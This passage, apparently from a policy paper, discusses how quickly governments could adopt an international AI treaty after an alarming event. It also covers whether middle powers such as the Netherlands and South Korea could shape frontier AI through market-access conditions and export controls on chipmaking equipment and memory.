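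Supporters of a strong treaty reply that agreements that can be adopted quickly leave dangerous AI development untouched. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country, since otherwise another developer will catch up, and that delay makes control harder as chips spread and training becomes more efficient. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts urgent. On this view, an agreement should be judged by whether it changes what developers do rather than by how many governments can join within a year.

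Legislators can also act quickly when they are frightened. After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, New Zealand's parliament took 26 days to ban most semi-automatic weapons, by 119 votes to 1. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 went from introduction to law in six days. If a serious AI accident caused similar alarm, the usual timetable for a bill would be a poor guide to how long legislation would take.

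These cases have limits as precedents. New Zealand already had gun licences and police to enforce them, so its parliament mainly had to change which weapons were legal. British officials had already drafted much of the coronavirus act in a bill for an influenza pandemic. An AI act would often have to create a regulator and define which models it covers, and legislators are likely to make mistakes if they do that in a week.

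Chernobyl offers a closer comparison. Alarm over the accident led governments to agree within five months to warn one another about future ones. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which sets duties for how countries run their power stations, was not adopted until 1994 and entered into force in 1996, ten years after the accident. It still left inspection to each country.

Decision-makers also have to be alarmed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to model rival superpowers. In its model, a moratorium on superintelligence becomes rational for a state when it expects the harm from losing control to exceed the gains from dominance. The paper finds that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, though there are signs of change. A treaty that depends on alarm may therefore be impossible to adopt now but become feasible at short notice.

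Scher and colleagues illustrate, without recommending, a possible path to the treaty they propose. It starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China, then adds secure communication channels and voluntary disclosures, and only later turns to binding limits. Middle powers could use the time before binding limits to draft the bills that a stronger agreement would need. The OPCW's model legislation helped governments draft their laws after they had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but model legislation for AI could come before the treaty. Ministers need no approval to publish a draft bill, and legislators could examine it before an emergency forced them to vote.

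Light texts can still delay legislation if governments treat them as the end of the process. Negotiators can reduce that risk by writing a date for the next step into the text, as Villalobos and Maas recommend for protocols.

### Do middle powers have anything to regulate?

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would be effective only if both countries joined, and MIRI's draft gives each a veto. If Norway, Kenya and Canada agreed to license frontier training, their legislators might spend a year passing laws that applied to no company in any of the three countries.

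The usual proposal relies on market access, since a country can set conditions on what foreign companies sell to its people. The EU's AI Act already applies to general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer trained them. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and others under which an international organisation would certify countries that met common standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

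Market access gives a group of countries more leverage than one country, because a developer could more easily leave a single market. The group would have to resist pressure from Washington and Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that cooperation among middle powers depends on whether governments can agree on common objectives, find the resources and handle difficult domestic politics.

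Conditions on sale would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, even if a large group of countries adopted them, and a developer might run dangerous experiments for years before offering customers anything. Trade agreements also often forbid discrimination against foreign suppliers, so the conditions would have to apply equally to domestic companies or fit within an exception, such as the one for national security.

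Middle powers have more direct influence over hardware. Scher and colleagues note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI processors need. The two largest, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can already require licences for such exports, so they could coordinate their controls without new statutes. Belfield similarly proposes a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips that would build on export controls and put pressure on countries outside the system.

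Countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea could legally impose export controls quickly, but doing so would be politically difficult. They rely on American software, cloud services and military protection, and their chip companies earn much of their income from American and Chinese customers. Export controls would slow the supply of new equipment but would not affect the chips that developers already have. They could give Washington and Beijing a reason to negotiate, but they would not let the Dutch or South Korean governments see what a developer was doing inside an American or Chinese data centre.
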